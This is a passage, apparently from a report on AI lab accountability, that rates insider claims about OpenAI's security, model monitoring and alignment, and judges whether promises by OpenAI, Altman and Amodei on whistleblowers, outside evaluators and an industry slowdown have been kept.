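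| OpenAI's security was weak | Aschenbrenner (2024) | The New York Times revealed a 2023 break-in that OpenAI had not made public |
| OpenAI did not properly monitor new models during tests | Two employees, before July 2026 | OpenAI's report on the attack supports it |
| No lab knows how to align superintelligence | Hubinger and Marks (2026) | Pachocki wrote much the same about alignment that month |
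| OpenAI might cut off METR | Balesni (2026) | It had not done so by November |
| AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade | Hubinger (2026) | Nothing so far could confirm or refute it |

Insiders have been most reliable about things they saw at work, such as a contract or a lack of monitoring. Their guesses about motives and the future deserve less trust. The two employees who warned about monitoring are the clearest case of insiders being right in time to matter. Their warning reached executives without help from the press, and the executives could have acted on it before the attack.

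### Verdicts

- OpenAI's promise not to cancel vested units or enforce the ban on criticism (2024): kept, as far as outsiders can tell. Former staff have since criticised the company often and under their own names.
- OpenAI's assurance that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns (2026): disputed. It is broken if the stated reasons were a pretext, and kept if the investigation found real breaches. OpenAI has the records that could settle this.
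- Altman's promise of ongoing, employee-like access for outside evaluators (September 2026): kept so far, though the first phase began only in November.
- Amodei's and Altman's support for an industry-wide slowdown (2026): not yet tested, because the rest of the industry and the US government have not agreed to one.
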